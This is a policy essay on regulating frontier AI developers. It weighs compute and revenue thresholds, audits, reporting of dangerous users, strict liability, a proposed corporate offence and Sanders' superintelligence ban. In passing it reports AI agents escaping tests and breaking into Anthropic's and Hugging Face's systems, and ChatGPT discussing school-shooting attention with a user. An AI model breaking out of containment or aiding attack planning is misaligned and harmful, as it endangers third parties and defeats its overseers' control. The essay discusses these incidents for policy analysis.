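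A threshold based on computing power will sometimes misclassify models. If a developer produces the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, its model could be just as dangerous and still fall below the threshold. New York also requires the computing to have cost more than $100 million, and this test will weaken as computing gets cheaper. If prices halve, a training run that costs $120 million today will cost $60 million and the law will no longer cover it.

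The threshold can also cover developers who did little of the computing. Illinois counts the original training together with any material modification, according to Morrison Foerster. Suppose a large company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a small firm then improves it with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above the threshold, so the small firm may become a frontier developer even though it did less than a fifth of the computing.

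Few models are above the line now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. By then, some developers will argue that a model above the line is nothing unusual. That argument is good only if the rest of the world has become better at defending itself, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous when many others can do the same.

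A better system would let developers challenge the presumption. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, but a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, which is reasonable because it knows the model best.

The stricter state duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a very poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train the most dangerous model without having to hire an auditor. A law that used only the revenue threshold would also cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarket chains.

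The revenue threshold makes more sense if the computing threshold helps determine which companies may be coerced at all, and the revenue threshold helps determine which of them can fairly bear the cost. An audit costing $2 million would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million, but 40% of the revenue of one with $5 million.

But being unable to afford a precaution is a poor excuse for endangering other people. A restaurant that cannot afford a refrigerator still may not serve spoiled meat. If a small developer trains a model above the computing threshold, the state could pay for part of its audit rather than waive it.

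### The developer with a clean record

In Illinois, a developer that has never hurt anyone and already takes every precaution its engineers can think of will still have to pay an auditor to confirm this every year. It could object for much the same reason as an expert driver who has to obey a speed limit on an empty road.

The developer's complaint is weaker in one way, because a clean record may only mean that nobody has looked for harm. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, during which the company could honestly have said that its agents had never harmed anyone. An audit is one of the few ways to tell careful developers from lucky ones, so a developer cannot fairly ask to skip it on the grounds that it would pass.

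A careful developer also gains from rules that bind its rivals, because it can then spend money on safety without falling behind them. An article in Lawfare argues that AI companies have an incentive to cut corners on safety because any company that slows down alone may lose ground to the others, even if all of them would rather slow down.

These replies have limits. Once a developer has passed several thorough audits, the state has much better evidence that the developer is careful and could reasonably audit it less often. A heavier burden than an audit would also be harder to defend. If the law required every developer to close for six months whenever any of them had an accident, a careful developer could fairly object that it was bearing the consequences of other companies' mistakes.

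### Dangerous users, cloud customers and defensive tools

A duty to report dangerous users might only require a company to tell the police about a credible threat that its staff already know about, as in the dispute over Tumbler Ridge. A broader duty would also require the company to monitor conversations to discover threats.

*It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) describes a man who exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before he shot nine people at Florida State University, killing two. A duty to report known threats would have helped only if someone at the company had read the messages in time. Preventing the attack might have required software that monitored every conversation and staff who could call the police within minutes.

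Carla had to pass on what she knew, but nobody suggested that she should listen at her neighbours' doors. Monitoring everyone is a much heavier burden, and it falls mostly on innocent users. However, a chatbot may do more than reveal a user's plans. Meyer reports that ChatGPT discussed which kinds of school shooting would attract national attention. If a product helps a user plan an attack, the company has enabled it, so even the harm-causation view may allow the state to require the company to monitor for such conversations.

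*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange 2026) argues that developers of assistants that people come to rely on owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty is a good reason not to pass embarrassing conversations to the police, but reporting a user's plan to kill someone need not betray the user, since a friend or adviser who owes you loyalty need not keep quiet about such a plan.

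Customer checks by cloud companies are closer to Mill's poison register. Cloud companies rent out the powerful computers that developers use to train AI models. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, to make it harder for anyone to train models for malicious cyber activity, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* notes that other industries already have similar requirements.

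In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Like Bea, the cloud company supplies something useful that a few customers may misuse. A quick identity check is a light burden, and anyone who thinks anonymous sales of poison are risky can say the same of anonymous computing. But the 2024 proposal would have covered only foreign customers. Nationality is a crude guide to danger, since most foreign customers are harmless and an attacker may be American. The amount of computing a customer rents would be a better guide.

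Defensive tools are the hardest case in the table. Suppose a developer, Ajax, is about to release a model that is very good at finding security faults. Attackers will then be able to use it against hospitals. Both views allow the law to require Ajax to give hospitals a month to find and repair their faults before the release, because Ajax would otherwise expose them to a risk.

Brook keeps its model secure and has no plans to release it. If the state orders Brook to help hospitals defend themselves against Ajax's model, the only ground for the order is that Brook can help, as with the order to lend the filter, so only the harm-prevention view permits it.

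Even if such an order is justified, the state should ask for a list of faults, not the model. A model that finds weaknesses for hospitals can also find them for attackers, and each extra copy is another that somebody could steal. Brook could instead check the hospitals' software and send them the results.

Most ways of strengthening defences are less coercive than this. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) recommend defensive measures over restrictions on dangerous abilities where possible. Their examples include improving ventilation to protect against engineered diseases and using AI to repair security faults. Governments can pay for much of this without ordering developers to do anything.

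### Who should answer for the harm

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from manufacturing chips to using the finished products. They argue that a law is more likely to work if legislators identify the harm they want to prevent and the actor best placed to prevent it.

Who is best placed to prevent a harm depends on the harm. When agents escape from a test before a product exists, only the developer and its contractors can do much about it. When somebody uses an AI tool to write misleading advertisements, the company that runs the tool may know far more about the user's purpose than the developer does. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules aimed at earlier stages tend to be blunter, because the same ability can help write a fraudulent email or an honest one. The harm-causation view also rules out imposing a duty on an actor who is well placed to help but has not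 caused or risked the harm.

Governments also have to choose between setting rules in advance and imposing liability after harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein think advance rules are more valuable when the harm is irreversible, but such rules require legislators to predict what will go wrong. Liability lets courts learn from events, but victims bear the loss first and may lack the money or time to sue.

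Supporters of the harm-causation view have a reason to prefer liability, because a developer pays only after its system has hurt someone. Another article in Lawfare explains that American developers already owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. In Europe, a new directive will make it easier from December to claim compensation for defective AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

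The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that reasonable care is too weak a standard for AI developers. If you hit someone with your car, a court asks whether you were speeding or drunk, but not whether you should have been driving such a large car. Similarly, a developer that took all the usual precautions would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew those precautions might fail. Weil would make developers strictly liable, like people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, so they would pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been.

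Making a careful developer pay for harm it causes seems fair to the developer as well as to its victims. Someone has to bear the loss, and the developer chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it. Having to pay does not imply that the developer did anything wrong.

But no company could pay for the deaths of a million people. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the threat of paying damages gives it no reason to prevent an even larger one. Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe.

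Charging developers for near misses works only if there are enough near misses for each disaster. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, and a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for any one incident. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can charge $5 billion for each, and developers will face the full cost of the risk. If there are only ten, courts would have to charge $500 billion for each but could collect only $10 billion, for a total of $100 billion, or 2% of the damage. Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, the state may have to approve models in advance.

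Weil's solution also needs victims who are willing to sue. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", which makes it the sort of event Weil has in mind. But Hugging Face did not sue. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Because no court could award punitive damages, nobody should rely on private lawsuits alone.

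The state may also make one developer pay for another's share of the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes that all the frontier developers in a chain should be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose one company, Ajax, builds a model and another, Crane, modifies it. The modified model does $100 million of damage, and a court decides that Ajax contributed 10% and Crane 90%. If Crane is bankrupt, Ajax would have to pay the full $100 million.

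Ajax can fairly complain that $90 million of this is Crane's debt. The victims can reply that they contributed nothing to the harm, and that Ajax could have required Crane to carry insurance before letting it use the model. That reply is good if Ajax chose Crane as a customer, but weaker if Crane just downloaded the model. Brook owes nothing in either case, because it is not in the chain.

### Convicting a company

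Slabe thinks damages are not enough, because they move money between parties without condemning anyone. Existing criminal law usually requires a human with a guilty mind, and an AI agent is not human. He therefore proposes a new offence, based on a British law against failing to prevent fraud.

The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed it. Using a system inside the company would count as deploying it, so the offence would cover accidents during testing. The company could then defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

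A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes that the law, including criminal law, should treat anyone who deploys an AI system as though they had done whatever the system did, even if nobody was at fault. One commenter objected that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself.

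The commenter is right about criminal law. When a court convicts a company, it declares that the company did wrong, and Slabe argues that convicting a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would weaken that message. Strict liability for damages avoids this problem because courts can award damages without blaming anyone.

Slabe writes that a responsible company would have "little to worry about", but that is true only if the company can prove it was responsible. A court could convict a developer that took sensible precautions but kept poor records of them. Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence, and that keeping good records is a small burden for a business whose mistakes could be so serious.

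Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that liability for carelessness can discourage companies from looking for dangers, since evidence that they knew about a risk may count against them. Slabe's offence reduces this problem, because a company that never looked would struggle to prove that it took reasonable precautions. It doesn't remove it, because if a company finds a danger and releases the model anyway, its own findings are the best evidence against it.

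Both views permit Slabe's offence, because it applies only when a company's own system has done harm. A developer whose systems have harmed no one does not commit the offence, even if the developer is reckless.

### Uses that the developer did not choose

Developers often object that they cannot control what other people do with their models. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that motor makers would close down or make motors too small to be useful if the law held them liable for every harmful use. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes the comparison.

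A motor maker loses control of a motor once it leaves the factory, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can still refuse requests and close accounts. Weil similarly argues that nobody can make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones.

Ng's comparison works better for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The developer can no longer refuse anything once people have their own copies, but it still chooses whether to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for five years, but only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable.

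If tests before release show that a model can help people attack power stations, and someone then removes its safeguards and uses it for such an attack, the developer can hardly claim to be surprised. If someone spends two years training the model to do something that no test had suggested, the original developer's part in the harm is much smaller. The objection therefore limits what developers should pay for, but it gives them no reason to avoid testing their models and has no bearing on what their agents do inside the company.

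### Stopping everyone

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence" and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

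Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but President Trump remains in office, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying of superintelligence that he will "encourage it, not rein it in".

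The summary defines superintelligence both as systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity and as systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The harm principle fits the first definition much better, because that definition includes a harm. Matching people at accountancy, translation and chess does not by itself make a system dangerous, so supporters of a ban on such systems would need evidence that general ability brings a definite risk.

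Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions further criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to enter secured computer systems without permission. If that ability alone were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent.

A pause would also stop developers whose next models would have been harmless, so it needs a stronger case than an audit does. Its supporters have to show that it would reduce the danger, because if every developer stopped for a year and then carried on as before, the same accidents would happen a year later. Sanders and Casar answer that the new agency would use the time to write rules and set up a way to review models.

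The bill's sponsors also have to consider developers in other countries. A pause in the United States would remove only part of the danger if those developers continued, and could increase it if less careful companies took the lead. The sponsors would seek international agreements and use export controls, but they cannot be sure that other governments will agree.

A narrower measure might be enough. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a particular developer's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is fairer to careful developers, because officials would need evidence about the company they wanted to stop. But if a company can miss its own agents' break-ins for three months, officials may not find that evidence until the catastrophe has begun.

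Broader measures are harder to defend. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A builder could do nothing to end this ban, however safe its customers were, because the ban would last until legislators agreed on a law.

The harm of delaying benefits also counts. Police who hold a swimmer back from a drowning child do more than fail to help the child, and a pause similarly holds back people who would develop new medicines for patients. The comparison is looser for medicines that nobody has invented yet, since we cannot say which patients would have lived. But those patients should still count, because supporters of a pause rightly count the victims of a future catastrophe, whom we cannot name either.

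Suppose a one-year pause would cause 50,000 deaths by delaying medical research. If it were meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the pause would have to reduce the probability of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 20 to prevent more deaths than it caused. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on earth, a reduction of just over 1 in 160,000 would be enough. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on which catastrophe there is evidence for.

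Some developers might welcome a pause that also bound their rivals. Mill discussed a similar case in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), in which all factory workers would be better off with a nine-hour day, but each would gain by working ten hours while the others worked nine. A law could then help them do what they all wanted. If every frontier developer would prefer to slow down but none dares to do so alone, a pause would hardly go against their will. A developer that wants to continue has a stronger complaint. A short pause tied to a particular safeguard, such as proof that test agents cannot reach the internet, would be much easier to justify to that developer than a permanent ban.
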